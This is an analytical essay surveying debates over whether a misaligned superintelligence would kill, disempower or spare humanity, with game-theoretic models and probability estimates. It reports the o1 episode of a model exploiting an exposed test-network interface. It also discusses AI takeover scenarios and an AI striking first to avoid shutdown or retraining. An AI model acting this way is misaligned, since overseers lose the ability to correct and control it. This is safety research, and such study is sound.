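Yudkowsky gives an early example of an AI that "goes hard". In 2024 OpenAI tested its model o1 on computer security exercises that required breaking into a machine to read hidden text. In one exercise the target machine failed to start. The model scanned the test network, found a control interface that the testers had left open by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the target with a command to print the hidden text. Yudkowsky traces this persistence to o1's training, which rewarded chains of reasoning that reached correct answers and so taught the model to notice errors and try other routes. He expects training on harder problems to produce more of it. The chess program Stockfish has no feelings about winning, yet it contests every pawn, and a version that gave away one or two would be no simpler to build.

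The o1 episode is good evidence of persistence but much weaker evidence of an unlimited appetite, because the model had a small, definite task and stopped when it had the text. Yudkowsky gives two further arguments that a persistent AI would have such an appetite. The first is that an AI with a hundred different wants needs only one that it can always satisfy a little better by using more energy. The second is that a lazy AI might find that building a successor that isn't lazy takes the least effort. Both arguments are plausible, but neither shows how often real training would produce such an AI.

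### Why trade would not protect humans

A superintelligence could presumably make anything that people make, using fewer resources, so it would have little reason to give them sunlight in exchange for work. Yudkowsky compares hoping for such a trade to hoping that Bernard Arnault will pay $77 for a single Oreo. Arnault would have to value the cookie at more than $77 and be unable to get one for less elsewhere.

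Economists have a well-known reply, which is the law of comparative advantage. Each side gains by producing whatever it gives up least to produce, even if the other side is better at everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries that make hotdogs and buns, each of which wants 30 of both:

| | Hours to make 10 hotdogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
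|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Freedonia could make 2.25 buns in the time it takes to make one hotdog, while Sylvania could make only 1.5. Both countries therefore gain if Freedonia trades buns for Sylvania's hotdogs at two buns per hotdog. Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 hotdogs, which saves Freedonia one hour and Sylvania five.

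The law assumes that Sylvania's workers go on existing. Suppose Freedonia can copy its own workers, as an AI can copy itself, and that an hour of work uses the same amount of food in either country. If Freedonia seized the food that supports Sylvania's 50 hours of work, it could run 50 more hours of its own, almost enough to make everything it wants twice over, while trade saves it only one hour. On these numbers, Freedonia does far better by replacing the Sylvanians than by trading with them, even though the law still holds.

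After cars arrived, a horse's work was often worth less than its hay, and the number of horses fell dramatically. Soares thinks cows survive partly because we can't yet turn the materials in a cow into something more useful, and that their numbers may fall too if laboratories learn to grow meat. Likewise, he expects an AI to stop trading with people once it can rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner. Yudkowsky adds that Europeans who reached the Americas could not always get richer by trading peacefully, because the land was sometimes worth more to them than the labour of the people who lived on it.

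Econlib points out that even where trade continues, comparative advantage doesn't determine how the two sides divide the gains, so a worker's share could still be too small to live on. The hotdog calculation also leaves out the cost of seizing someone else's property, which people who rely on trade and law expect to be high. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* that AIs could respect one another's property without respecting ours, much as people respect one another's property but don't consider it theft when a farmer takes a hen's eggs.

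### Why partly good values might not give a partly good future

Many of the horses that remain are alive because some people enjoy having them around, and Soares agrees that an AI that felt that way about humans would not kill them. He and Yudkowsky therefore have to explain why an AI trained on human writing and rewarded for being helpful would not pick up enough human values to treat people reasonably well.

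Yudkowsky and Soares's central claim in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* is that partly good values do not lead to a partly good outcome. In an example Yudkowsky first used in a 2009 essay, engineers give a superintelligence every human value except a liking for novelty, and it works out the best possible day and repeats it for ever. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect this to happen, since engineers who could get everything else right could almost certainly stop the AI from acting before they had finished their work. They use the example to support the fragility of value, the claim that a future shaped by values that lack one important part of human values would be worth little to humans.

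The claim depends on how the parts of a good life combine. Suppose there are ten equally important parts, and let $x_1$ to $x_{10}$ measure how much of each a future contains, from 0 to 1. If we simply add them up, a future without novelty still scores nine out of ten. Value is fragile if the parts multiply:

$$V=x_1\times x_2\times\cdots\times x_{10}.$$

If any one part is zero, the whole product is zero. A powerful AI that doesn't value one of the parts is also likely to reduce it to nearly zero, because supplying any of it would use resources that could go towards the other nine.

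Real human values probably lie between the sum and the product. Few people would want to live the same day for ever, but many would prefer it to being killed, so such a life can't be worth exactly nothing. Fragility is easier to believe about the long-term future than about survival. In *Losing the Future*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine galaxies filled with copies of the smallest brain that can feel pleasure, each feeling as much of it as possible for ever. This is very close to Bostrom's hedonium, and they call it a tragedy because it would contain happiness but no friendship, variety or anything else people care about.

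They doubt that the future would contain even the pleasure. A feature will last into the distant future mainly if something wants it there, and they guess that a superintelligence could plan well without being conscious, as the chess computer Deep Blue did. When asked for a number, they put the chance that it would care about consciousness at well under 50%, and the chance that it would care about happy experiences lower still, though they say neither would shock them. Complicated values wouldn't necessarily make the outcome better. In Soares's parable in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an AI fills galaxies with puppet shows in which no two puppets ever say the same thing, but nobody is there to watch.

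Fragility matters less if the AI leaves people alone with some resources, because people can supply their own novelty. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this by distinguishing an AI that has all human values but gives them little weight from one that has only some of them. An AI that gave complete human values a billionth of the total weight might use a billionth of the universe well, perhaps after more resources had stopped being useful for its other goals, whereas an AI that had nine-tenths of human values at full weight might use the whole universe badly. They expect hurried training to produce something closer to the second AI, with far less than nine-tenths of human values.

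### What could go wrong with a little care

The two suppose that an AI picks up a preference for "free people getting what they want", among millions or billions of others, and spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe on it. They still expect a bad outcome, because the AI's other preferences would distort this one. They compare the AI to the many people who want to preserve nature but, if they could redesign it, would probably remove the mosquitoes that kill children, or at least provide an anaesthetic for animals that larvae eat alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to edit them too. Soares wrote in 2023 that an AI is moderately likely to care a tiny bit about something rather like humans. But he expects it to make an improved imitation of us, which he counts as killing us.

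How much distortion to expect depends on what else the AI wants. A preference for titanium cubes gives it no reason to make people more cheerful or more obedient, but does give it a reason to keep them in a form that uses few resources, perhaps as computer simulations. An AI with many preferences about minds and behaviour would have much more reason to interfere, and training on human writing might well produce such preferences.

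The phrase "free people getting what they want" also has many possible meanings. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as examples, and they stress that they are not predictions:

| What the AI's preference amounts to | What could follow | What people lose |
|---|---|---|
| Grant any wish within a small budget | Somebody wishes for humanity's destruction | Survival |
| Grant wishes, but keep people apart for safety | All but the most careful ruin their minds or lives | Life together, and any common government |
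| Satisfy every present desire on a small habitable world | Spite and vengeance fill it with cruelty | Protection from one another |
| Govern by the values of the 2020s | The rules stay the same as people grow wiser | Self-government |
| Let people change, but steer the change | They turn into whatever the AI prefers | Self-government, and perhaps survival |
| Count nearly all animals as people | The AI builds a paradise for nematode worms | Most of the reserved share |
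| Copy human brains into a simulation and leave it alone | The first people to master it become permanent dictators | Self-government, and survival for anyone copied by force |

An AI could make any of these mistakes without misunderstanding English. *Will AI treat us as its “parents”?* explains that an AI might know exactly what people mean by a word such as "care" and still want something else that its training happened to reward. Its examples include freezing us in amber, keeping us alive against our will, and giving a last generation a comfortable life while preventing it from having children. The computer scientist Conitzer gives a reason to expect trouble even with careful instructions. If ants had once been able to align humans with their interests, they would have had to write the rules in ant concepts, which poorly describe most of what humans can do. A superintelligence would likewise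 have options that the people choosing its goals had not thought of.

In most rows of the table, people stay alive, at least for a while, but they usually lose the power to run their own lives. So if an AI did care a little, these examples would be good grounds for expecting disempowerment but fairly weak grounds for expecting extinction. To conclude that everyone would die, Yudkowsky and Soares also need their other prediction, that the AI would not develop even this much care, or would lose it once it began to reflect on and modify itself.

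### What they concede, and why they blame haste

Neither author claims to be certain. In *Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?* they say that they mostly expect a superintelligence to kill us, "but only mostly". The most plausible way they see for people to survive is for the AI to keep records of them and sell a copy to distant aliens, who would then simulate the people in a kind of zoo. Soares gives a low probability to a milder outcome, in which humanity survives but stays confined to the Solar System with primitive technology.

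They also accept that someone could build a superintelligence with good values, and they want humanity to do so one day. They think its builders could specify those values indirectly, by giving it the goal of doing what we mean, or what we would mean if we were wiser. This is close to Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, and it avoids having to list and weight every human desire, which they consider hopeless. The AI would still need to correctly understand who "we" are and what we are trying to do. Even more important, they think, it would have to let humans correct it after a mistake. They expect this willingness to be hard to preserve as the AI grows more capable, because a correction stops it from achieving its current goals.

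Yudkowsky and Soares blame haste partly because companies now train a very large network until it behaves well, without designing its goals or understanding them in detail. They compare this with evolution, which selected humans for having descendants and produced creatures that crave ice cream, an example Lawfare repeats in its account of their book. Craving sugar and fat helped people survive when both were scarce, but stopped helping once people could build supermarkets. Similarly, an AI that acts kindly 95% of the time in training may have goals that lead to kindness only while its options are limited. A superintelligence would have far more options than any system its developers had tested.

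With other technologies, engineers find such faults by building something, seeing it fail and trying again. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would not give anyone a second attempt, so the builders have to understand its goals before they switch it on. That takes time, and a developer with rivals close behind has little to spare. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* describes the companies as in a race to the bottom, with enormous incentives and weak restraints.

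Yudkowsky and Soares's argument implies that slowing down would not be enough by itself. If current training methods can't give an AI the right goals, a company that spent ten more years on the same methods would probably still fail. The extra time would help only if researchers used it to learn how to choose an AI's goals and check them. But if ordinary training already gives AI systems a fair amount of real concern for people, the danger is smaller than they think, and even a modest increase in safety effort might help a great deal.

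## The view that a little kindness would be enough for survival

Greenblatt accepts that AI systems would kill everyone if they had effectively all the power and no motive to keep humans alive. He and Christiano disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about how likely such systems are to lack that motive. Sparing humans would use between a billionth and a trillionth of an AI's resources, so a very weak motive could be enough.

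In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano calculated that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year for the whole species, and a millionth is about $100 million. He thinks most societies would spend far more than $100 on things they care about only slightly, such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He guesses that we would spend much more than a millionth of our resources on protecting what weaker creatures want.

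Christiano uses "kindness" in a narrow sense. Someone who is kind to cows in this sense cares at least slightly whether the actual cows get what they want, even though the cows have no power to insist on it. Someone who merely likes the look of cows might be just as happy with prettier replacements.

He also expects an AI's preferences to be messy, with many parts that training produced more or less separately. Suppose an AI has $n$ independent preferences of equal weight, and each has a chance $p$ of being a kind one. The chance that at least one of them is kind is

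$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If an AI has a thousand preferences and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being kind, the chance that at least one is kind is 63%. One kind preference would have a thousandth of the total weight, which is a million times more than a billionth. But the 63% figure assumes that the preferences are independent. If a single feature of training decides whether all thousand are kind, the chance falls to one in a thousand.

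### What one kind species shows

Humans are the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed, and Christiano thinks they are kind in his sense. He takes Yudkowsky and Soares to be about 90% sure that an AI's kindness would be below a trillionth. That would make AIs at least a million times less kind than humans, and he doesn't see what could justify such confidence.

One objection is that we ask whether AIs would be kind only because we are kind ourselves, just as any species might pick out its own quirks and suppose that other minds share them. Christiano replies that this would be a fair complaint about art, since we would ask whether AIs like art only because we like it ourselves. But he argues that any species about to build a powerful AI, kind or not, would want to know whether the AI would kill them.

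As Christiano summarises it, Yudkowsky argues that human kindness came from a long list of accidents that an AI's history would not contain. Our ancestors needed to trade favours, couldn't keep exact track of favours or kinship, used empathy to predict one another, and had religions that taught kindness. Christiano thinks a long list makes kindness look less unusual. If a species' kindness is the sum of $n$ independent influences of similar size, the variation between species, relative to the average, is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. With ten influences, it is about a third as large as with one. He adds that an AI would have its own influences towards kindness, because developers reward it for pleasing people and train it to imitate humans, many of whom are kind.

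This reply works only if each influence adds some kindness on its own. If a mind needs all ten to become kind, a longer list makes kindness less likely, just as value is fragile if losing any one part destroys the whole. Christiano thinks the influences seem to add, but neither side has evidence that would settle the question.

The counterargument Christiano found most convincing is that evolution shaped human feelings while our ancestors were not very clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes clever. If they train it long enough on tasks where kindness is a serious handicap, it will stop being kind. Christiano doubts that ordinary training tasks are like this. But some might be, and a developer racing to build the most effective agent for business or war would probably use more of them.

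Other readers thought Christiano was too generous about humans. One pointed out that our species produced both St Francis, who preached to animals, and Spinoza, who argued that their suffering didn't matter. A little kindness also doesn't help much if a stronger preference conflicts with it. Another reader observed that people may spend more than a millionth of their resources on animal welfare, but far more on meat, cheese and eggs.

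In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov gives a good reason why farm animals may be the wrong comparison. They suffer because they are useful to us, and a mature superintelligence would have no use for people. He thinks a better comparison is a civilisation of intelligent octopuses that we could preserve safely, using very few resources. Most of us probably wouldn't let it die out.

We can't infer how common kindness is from humans alone. Soares restated Christiano's argument as starting from a 50% chance that the next type of mind is also kind, which details about human history might reduce to 10% but not to 0.1%. That reasoning seems about right. One example is weak evidence that other minds will be kind, but with that example, it's hard to defend near-certainty that they won't be.

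### Whether a kind AI would leave people as they are

Soares doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the fish, but if the same $5 could satisfy them in a way that eventually taught the fish the meaning of friendship, he would choose that instead. He thinks humans who met a young alien civilisation would likewise be tempted to improve it.

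An AI might not preserve humanity even if doing so took very few of its resources. It may be willing to spend a billionth of them on something like humanity, but then find another use for that billionth that it slightly prefers.

Christiano replied that if most people tried to help a creature and found that it hated the help, they would try something else. Some utilitarians might press on, but he considers them unusual. He imagined a weaker species awaiting the arrival of humans. One member hopes the humans will let them carry on with a trillionth of the universe. Another predicts the humans will remake their society in a way the species would find as bad as murder. Christiano thinks the first outcome is more realistic, because people who try to respect others' wishes usually leave them some freedom to run their own lives.

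But Soares was more worried about creatures who accept help at each step and end up in a state they would have rejected at the start. Teenagers often hold foolish philosophies, and some would commit to them permanently if they had the power. Babies are an even harder case, since it isn't clear whether an AI that satisfied a baby's preferences would let it grow up. Christiano answered that an AI doesn't have to solve every such puzzle to avoid outcomes that people consider as bad as death.

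Their views were closer by the end. Soares granted that people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent even a trillionth of its resources on their preferences in precisely the right way. He also moved somewhat towards thinking that a misaligned AI would warp people instead of killing them. He remained much more sceptical that an AI would treat people as they would reasonably want, and wasn't sure whether his confidence in his view was above 90%.

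Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, raised a different problem. Even an AI that starts out kind may decide on reflection that the beings who exist now aren't special, and that creating better ones would be kinder. He compared this to our own loss of interest in sky gods. We stopped making offerings to them because we no longer think about the world in those terms, not because we became more selfish.

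Christiano doubts that humans would give up 99% of their kindness to existing creatures if they thought for longer, and Greenblatt finds it implausible that most people would end up wanting to kill others who wish to live. Nesov suggests that the simplest kind of respect for a weaker being is to leave it alone. An AI with a rule against interfering would have less reason to look for improvements than one trying to make people as well off as possible. This is a reasonable answer to both Habryka and Soares, but it works only if training produces something like Carlsmith's tolerance, not just an interest in human welfare.

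One reader objected that an AI with a trillionth of kindness might also have a trillionth of some nastier human motive, such as enjoying power over others or the suffering of enemies. Christiano thinks spite is less likely in AIs than in humans because it would rarely help an AI during training. The reader replied that spite might develop if developers trained AIs to compete with one another or tried to teach them a sense of justice. Christiano estimates that an AI takeover has about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, and in that estimate he allows for some AIs having preferences about humans that are incompatible with our survival.

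### How Greenblatt reaches his estimate

Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research give the most detailed estimate. He assumes that misaligned AIs have taken over and considers three ways people might die: as a by-product of industrial expansion, because the AIs want to kill or drastically alter them, or during the takeover.

He starts with industrial expansion. He guesses an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough. It might fail because the AIs are impatient or are racing one another. They might also never get round to it, just as human organisations are very bad at carrying out extremely small priorities, even those that need few resources. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives 68%, which he rounds to 70%.

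He then assigns a 30% chance that the motive is large, meaning more than a thousandth of what the AIs care about. A large motive would overcome most of these obstacles, so he lowers the chance of failure from 20% to 15%. The chance that a motive exists and is enough becomes $0.85\times0.85$, or 72%. In the other 28% of cases, expansion would kill most people. He reduces the 28% to about 25% because some AIs may not want to expand quickly.

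| Cause of death | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| Active motives to kill or alter people | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | No figure, but 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The takeover figures assume that industrial expansion hasn't already caused extinction. If we treat the three causes as independent, the total chance of extinction is

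$$1-(0.85\times0.96\times0.95)\approx22\%,$$

which is close to Greenblatt's own total of about 25%. He estimates that around 35% of people die in the remaining 75% of cases. Expected deaths are therefore $0.25+(0.75\times0.35)$, or 51% of everyone alive, which he gives as around 50%.

The arithmetic is sound, but every input is a guess. The 85% matters most. If we lower it to 50% and leave Greenblatt's other assumptions roughly as they are, the chance of extinction rises to nearly 40%.

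One commenter on the notes shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions but put the chance that the AIs would care at all at no more than 10–15%. With that figure in place of 85%, extinction becomes slightly more likely than not. The commenter put the chance that an AI would have learned suitable preferences in training at only about 1%, reasoning that its care for humans would have to still work once it became superintelligent, and that developers who could manage that would probably have prevented the takeover. If developers tried and failed, the commenter expected the result to be more like crude simulated humans who praise the AI all day.

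This objection assumes that an AI would care about humans only if developers had nearly succeeded in making it do so. Christiano thinks a little kindness could arise without their success, because humans became kind without anyone trying to make them so. The gap between 85% and 15% therefore comes mostly from a disagreement about how training shapes an AI's values.

The same commenter imagined an AI that counts killing one person as a loss of 1, a star in human hands as a gain of 10 and a star in its own hands as a gain of 1,000. Killing eight billion people would be as bad as losing eight million stars, so the AI would gladly give up the Solar System to avoid doing so. But it wouldn't give humans a second star, because that would be a net loss of 990.

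On these illustrative numbers, humans fare badly if the AI also has to wait. A month's delay would lose it about a quarter of a galaxy, or some 25 billion stars if a typical galaxy has a hundred billion. This AI would accept a delay of only about 15 minutes. To accept a month, it would have to value each living person at about three stars. That is still a tiny share of everything it could reach, but it would require much more than a faint dislike of killing.

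### Payment from simulators and distant civilisations

An AI that didn't care about people might still spare them if someone else would give it something in return. Greenblatt counts such exchanges towards his 85%, and Christiano thinks reasons of this kind probably matter more than an AI's own kindness.

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) describes one such arrangement. Suppose humanity, or a civilisation like it, builds a superintelligence with good values and spreads across the universe. The civilisation then runs many simulations of societies that are about to build advanced AI, and watches what happens when a misaligned AI takes over. If the AI permanently commits to leaving the simulated humans alone, the civilisation gives it ten real planets. If it harms them, or tries to find out whether it is in a simulation before committing, it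 gets at most a computer to run on.

A misaligned AI that takes over our world can't be sure that it isn't in one of these simulations. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to being in one. If it spares humanity, it gains ten planets with probability $p$ and loses the use of one planet with probability $1-p$. An AI that simply wants as many planets as possible should spare us if

$$10p>1-p,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\tfrac{1}{11}.$$

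The AI therefore needs to think there is a 9% chance that it is in such a simulation. The simulators can raise this chance by running more simulations. If only 1% of civilisations succeed, but each of those runs a thousand simulations, there are about ten simulated takeovers for every real one. The AI should then put the chance at about 91%.

Soares, writing as So8res, dismissed hopes of this general kind in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. He was responding partly to a suggestion that an AI devoted to paperclips might leave humanity a few stars for game-theoretic reasons. Matolcsi's proposal is a form of acausal trade, in which two parties who can't communicate each help the other because they predict that the other will do the same.

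In comments on that post, Soares considered a version in which the payment comes from other branches of the universe, meaning parallel histories that some physicists think quantum mechanics implies. He thought humanity's failure might already be nearly certain, in which case hardly any branches would have survivors to pay. If success required 75 quantum events to go our way, each with even odds, only one branch in about $4\times10^{22}$ would succeed. By his rough calculation, even if the survivors spent everything they owned, they would struggle to buy one star for the people in the branches that failed. Matolcsi answers that the AI can consider any civilisation roughly like ours, including versions of humanity that took a better path 200 years ago, and not only histories that split from ours today.

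Soares also objected that survivors wouldn't know what to offer, since one AI might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks. In Matolcsi's proposal, survivors wouldn't have to guess, because they could see what each simulated AI wants. A third objection is that survivors may prefer to keep their planets for themselves. Matolcsi says he would give up some of his own share, and that the plan needs only a few people willing to do the same. Soares did allow that survivors might end up buying humans an asteroid in many places, though he thought it looked doubtful.

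Matolcsi's answers show that the bargain could work, but he lists many ways it could fail. The AI might not take the idea of simulators seriously. Its goals might be so cruel that nobody decent would give it ten planets. It might also have to delay its expansion, and so lose far more than one planet. He thinks the simulators could compensate it by setting aside less than a ten-millionth of their resources.

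The bargain gives even less protection during the takeover. Matolcsi would reduce the AI's reward with each person it killed, but an AI racing to seize power cares far more about winning than about a few planets. He thinks it might drop nuclear weapons on the United States, though it probably would not drop them on Papua New Guinea for no reason.

Distant aliens might also pay for living humans or for stored records of their brains. Greenblatt notes that only a tiny fraction of civilisations would need to care. His sceptical commenter attributes most of the 10–15% to aliens, but says they would need to be sad about the loss of humans in particular, in a way that a trillion happy beings elsewhere couldn't make up for. Another reader, who found Soares's arguments more persuasive, thought that relying on helpful aliens amounted to giving up on the problem.

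Nobody can test whether such simulators or aliens exist. The possibility that they do is some reason not to be certain of extinction, but it would be unwise to rely on it heavily. Someone who gives it no weight should probably put the chance of a small motive below 85%.

### Why rivalry could defeat slight kindness

An AI with rivals has to give up much more to spare humans than a single AI in full control does. Suppose two AI systems control industries of equal size that double every month. If one stops expanding for a month to keep the Earth habitable, its rival ends up twice as large. A single AI in full control that paused for a month would lose about one part in 66 billion of what it could reach. If sparing humans had a billionth of the total weight in an AI's preferences, that would be easily enough to justify the pause for the single AI, but not nearly enough for the AI with a rival.

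Greenblatt and Christiano both give this as a reason why slight kindness might fail. Christiano adds that a weak AI might kill people to carry out a threat, or because it couldn't otherwise be sure they weren't dangerous.

Competition could also remove kindness gradually. One reader argued that AIs will build other AIs, and those best at seizing resources will produce the most successors. After many generations, a tiny concern for humans might disappear. It would survive only if some early AIs had it and the AIs learned to cooperate before competition removed it.

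Another reader replied that an AI with a small concern for humans can still do whatever it takes to stay powerful and act on that concern later. Selection would then do little to eliminate the concern. That seems right as long as humans can wait. But if the race is boiling the oceans, the AI has to build enormous shelters now or let people die, and its kindness may be too weak to justify the resources.

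Much therefore depends on whether AI systems can agree to slow down together. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues that superintelligences won't necessarily find a settlement that leaves all of them better off, although fighting is wasteful. A strategy can be the best choice given what an agent knows and still lead to a war that everyone regrets. For example, an AI that is unsure of its rival's strength might do best on average by refusing to back down, even though this sometimes leads to a fight.

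Nesov sees some hope in the period before any superintelligence exists. AIs only a little more capable than humans would face the same problem humans do, since a superintelligence might not share their values either. Once they had enough influence, they might impose a pause on its development. One reader thought this unlikely and expected any such AI to continue it.

Soares expects one AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly, so he worries less about drawn-out fights over resources. He is pessimistic because he thinks the winner won't care about people. Christiano is more hopeful that AIs will care, but expects rivalry to be the main danger. Both worries could be right. If AIs care only slightly about people and also have strong rivals, people would probably do badly, even though saving them would take very few resources.

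A race between developers makes that combination more likely, because it tends to leave several companies with systems of similar strength. A race might also lead to an earlier takeover by weaker AIs. Greenblatt expects weaker AIs to kill a larger fraction of people, because they would be less sure of winning otherwise.

### Survival without control

Even if slight kindness is enough for people to survive, they still lose control of their future. Nesov calls this permanent disempowerment and considers it the most likely result of the current course of AI development. Replying to a reader, he guessed a 20% chance of extinction and a 2% chance that humanity would get a significant part of the reachable universe. That leaves a nearly 80% chance that people survive with a tiny share of the resources.

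Life on that share could be very good. Nesov thinks a superintelligence that had decided to keep humanity could easily provide excellent health, safety and technology, and would have no reason to do it badly. It would also make sure that people could never threaten it, perhaps by denying them direct access to the physical world. People could have a great deal of freedom within these limits, but couldn't change them.

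The size of the share would eventually matter too. A person who wanted to become as capable as the ruling AIs would need more matter and computing power than humanity had. In the very distant future, as stars burn out and usable energy becomes scarce, a civilisation with a small store of energy would have to shrink or end sooner than one with a large store.

One reader worried that people would take Christiano to be promising a 50% chance of death and a 50% chance of a small utopia, which might sound better than delaying AI and dying of old age. Christiano replied that the chance of survival doesn't closely match the chance of kindness, since AIs might keep people alive for other reasons or have other plans for them. He considers losing control of the future with a 50% chance of death about 70% as alarming as losing control with a 90% chance of death. Greenblatt likewise thinks disagreements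 of this size shouldn't usually change what anyone does about AI.

Nesov thinks that if building superintelligence in the next ten years would leave humanity with a sliver of the universe, it would be better to wait even a thousand years and keep far more. About three galaxies move out of reach each year, so a thousand-year wait would lose about 3,000 of the roughly 17 billion within reach, or less than one part in five million. The wait would be much harder on people alive today, who might otherwise live to see AI cure ageing. Nesov replies that they could have their bodies frozen in the hope that later technology will revive them, but one of his readers thought the odds of that working were almost zero.

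## The view that trade and law would protect humans whatever the AI wants

Greenblatt and Christiano look for some small motive that might lead an AI to spare people. The economist Robin Hanson thinks we should worry more about whether an AI keeps the law than about its values. He compares the problem to having to leave your country and choose another. You would want a place where you could earn a living, buy what you need cheaply and not fear robbery, and you probably wouldn't choose it by looking up how its citizens answer surveys about their values.

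Hanson says we should want AIs to be law-abiding and productive partners while they are roughly as capable as people. Once AIs are vastly more capable, he says, we will have few skills to sell and will be more like pensioners choosing a country to retire to, who mainly need their neighbours to respect property. He expects our savings to buy a comfortable life on the margins of a vast, rich economy.

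One reply is that respect for the law is itself a value. If developers can reliably make an AI law-abiding, they can presumably give it other good values too, and if they can't, Hanson's pensioners are at risk. His view would be much stronger if even an AI that cared nothing about the law would benefit from obeying it.

### Why people and AIs might fight under present law

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein try to show how cooperating with humans could be in an AI's interest. They consider misaligned AIs of moderate power, which would have some chance of beating humanity but would risk a great deal by trying.

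Under present law an AI is its developer's property. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would gain by replacing it with one that shares 80%, so a misaligned AI can expect its owner to shut it down or retrain it. That gives the AI a reason to strike first, which gives people a stronger reason to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side either attacks, meaning that it tries to disempower the other permanently, or ignores the other:

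| | AIs attack | AIs ignore humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans ignore AIs | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, yet both end up with 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. The result depends on the order of the payoffs rather than their exact values, and Salib and Goldstein accept that other payoffs would give a different game.

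Threatening to punish the AI wouldn't help, because it already expects to lose everything. A promise never to shut it down would be hard for the AI to believe, since people would gain by breaking it. A contract not to fight would be unenforceable, because no court would be left if the AI broke it by destroying humanity.

Courts can enforce small bargains, though. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. Salib and Goldstein would therefore let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations already can. In their example, each exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have got from a surprise attack.

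That total treats a gain in the distant future as worth the same as a gain today. Salib and Goldstein say that allowing for impatience would generally just mean more exchanges, but this isn't true if the impatience is too great. If each side values the next exchange at a fraction $\delta$ of the present one, endless trade is worth

$$3+3\delta+3\delta^2+\cdots=\frac{3}{1-\delta},$$

which exceeds 5,000 only if $\delta$ is above 0.9994. At $\delta=0.99$, trading for ever is worth just 300. If the two sides trade every day, they can discount the future by about 20% a year and still prefer peace. If they trade once a year, they can discount it by only 0.06%.

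Even patient traders need some trust, because attacking is still the best response to someone who is about to attack. Let $V$ be the value of lasting trade and $p$ the chance that the other side will trade peacefully. Trading is the better choice if

$$pV>5{,}000p+1{,}000(1-p),\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{1{,}000}{V-4{,}000}.$$

Each side has to be 99.9% sure that the other will cooperate if $V$ is 5,001, but only 17% sure if $V$ is 10,000. Salib and Goldstein's proposal therefore works best when trade is worth far more than conquest. They add that granting the rights would help build trust by signalling that people intend to cooperate.

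### Settlement instead of war

Matthew Barnett (2024) wrote in his post *AI Rights for Human Safety* that an earlier version of the paper matched many of his own thoughts. Barnett now works at Mechanize, a startup that makes training environments for AI, and he favours developing AI quickly. He argues that an AI whose goals conflict with ours would probably negotiate, because war destroys things that both sides want.

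Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and give each side an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer any settlement that gives each more than 40%.

Rational opponents may still fight if they misjudge each other's strength, can't trust each other to keep an agreement, or want something they can't divide. Barnett sees no good reason to expect any of these problems between people and AIs. He puts the chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at around 5%, assuming that transformative AI arrives this century. Greenblatt's 25% isn't directly comparable because it assumes that misaligned AIs have already taken over.

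Both sides would plausibly prefer some settlement to war, but that settlement might still be very bad for people. An AI has no selfish reason to accept less than it could expect to win by fighting, so people can ask for no more than the AI would lose by going to war.

### A model of trade and theft

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, considers an AI that gives no weight to human welfare. Its goal is to make paperclips, which requires zinc that humans own. The AI moves first and either buys the zinc or steals it. If it steals the zinc, the humans either do nothing or spend resources to recover it and punish the AI, for example by cutting its electricity.

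| What happens | AI's payoff | Humans' payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The AI trades | $E_a$ | $E_h$ |
| The AI steals and humans do nothing | $S_a$ | $-H_h$ |
| The AI steals and humans punish it | $-P_a$ | $-C_h$ |

Unpunished theft is better for the AI than trade, and trade is better than punished theft, so $S_a>E_a>-P_a$. The humans will punish theft only if doing so harms them less than the theft does, meaning that $C_h<H_h$.

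Suppose the AI gets 4 from trading and 10 from a successful theft, but loses 5 if humans punish it. The humans lose 8 from a theft. If they lose 3 by punishing the AI, they will punish it, because losing 3 is better than losing 8. The AI foresees this and trades, since gaining 4 is better than losing 5.

Now suppose the AI has grown stronger, so that the humans would lose 12 by punishing it. They would rather lose the zinc. The AI foresees this too and steals, even though its goal is the same as before.

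A superintelligence could probably ignore any punishment. Thompson argues that it might still leave people something, because people who lose everything have no reason to mine more zinc. Suppose stealing everything gives the AI 100 this year but only 10 a year afterwards, while a tax gives it 30 every year. If it values next year's income at a fraction $\delta$ of this year's, it will prefer the tax when

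$$\frac{30}{1-\delta}\ge100+\frac{10\delta}{1-\delta},$$

which is true when $\delta$ is at least 0.78. Thompson thinks a superintelligence would probably be patient enough, since it has no natural lifespan. The same condition applies if there are several superintelligences and people can flee from one to another. Their departure then reduces the thief's future income, and it has a reason to take less.

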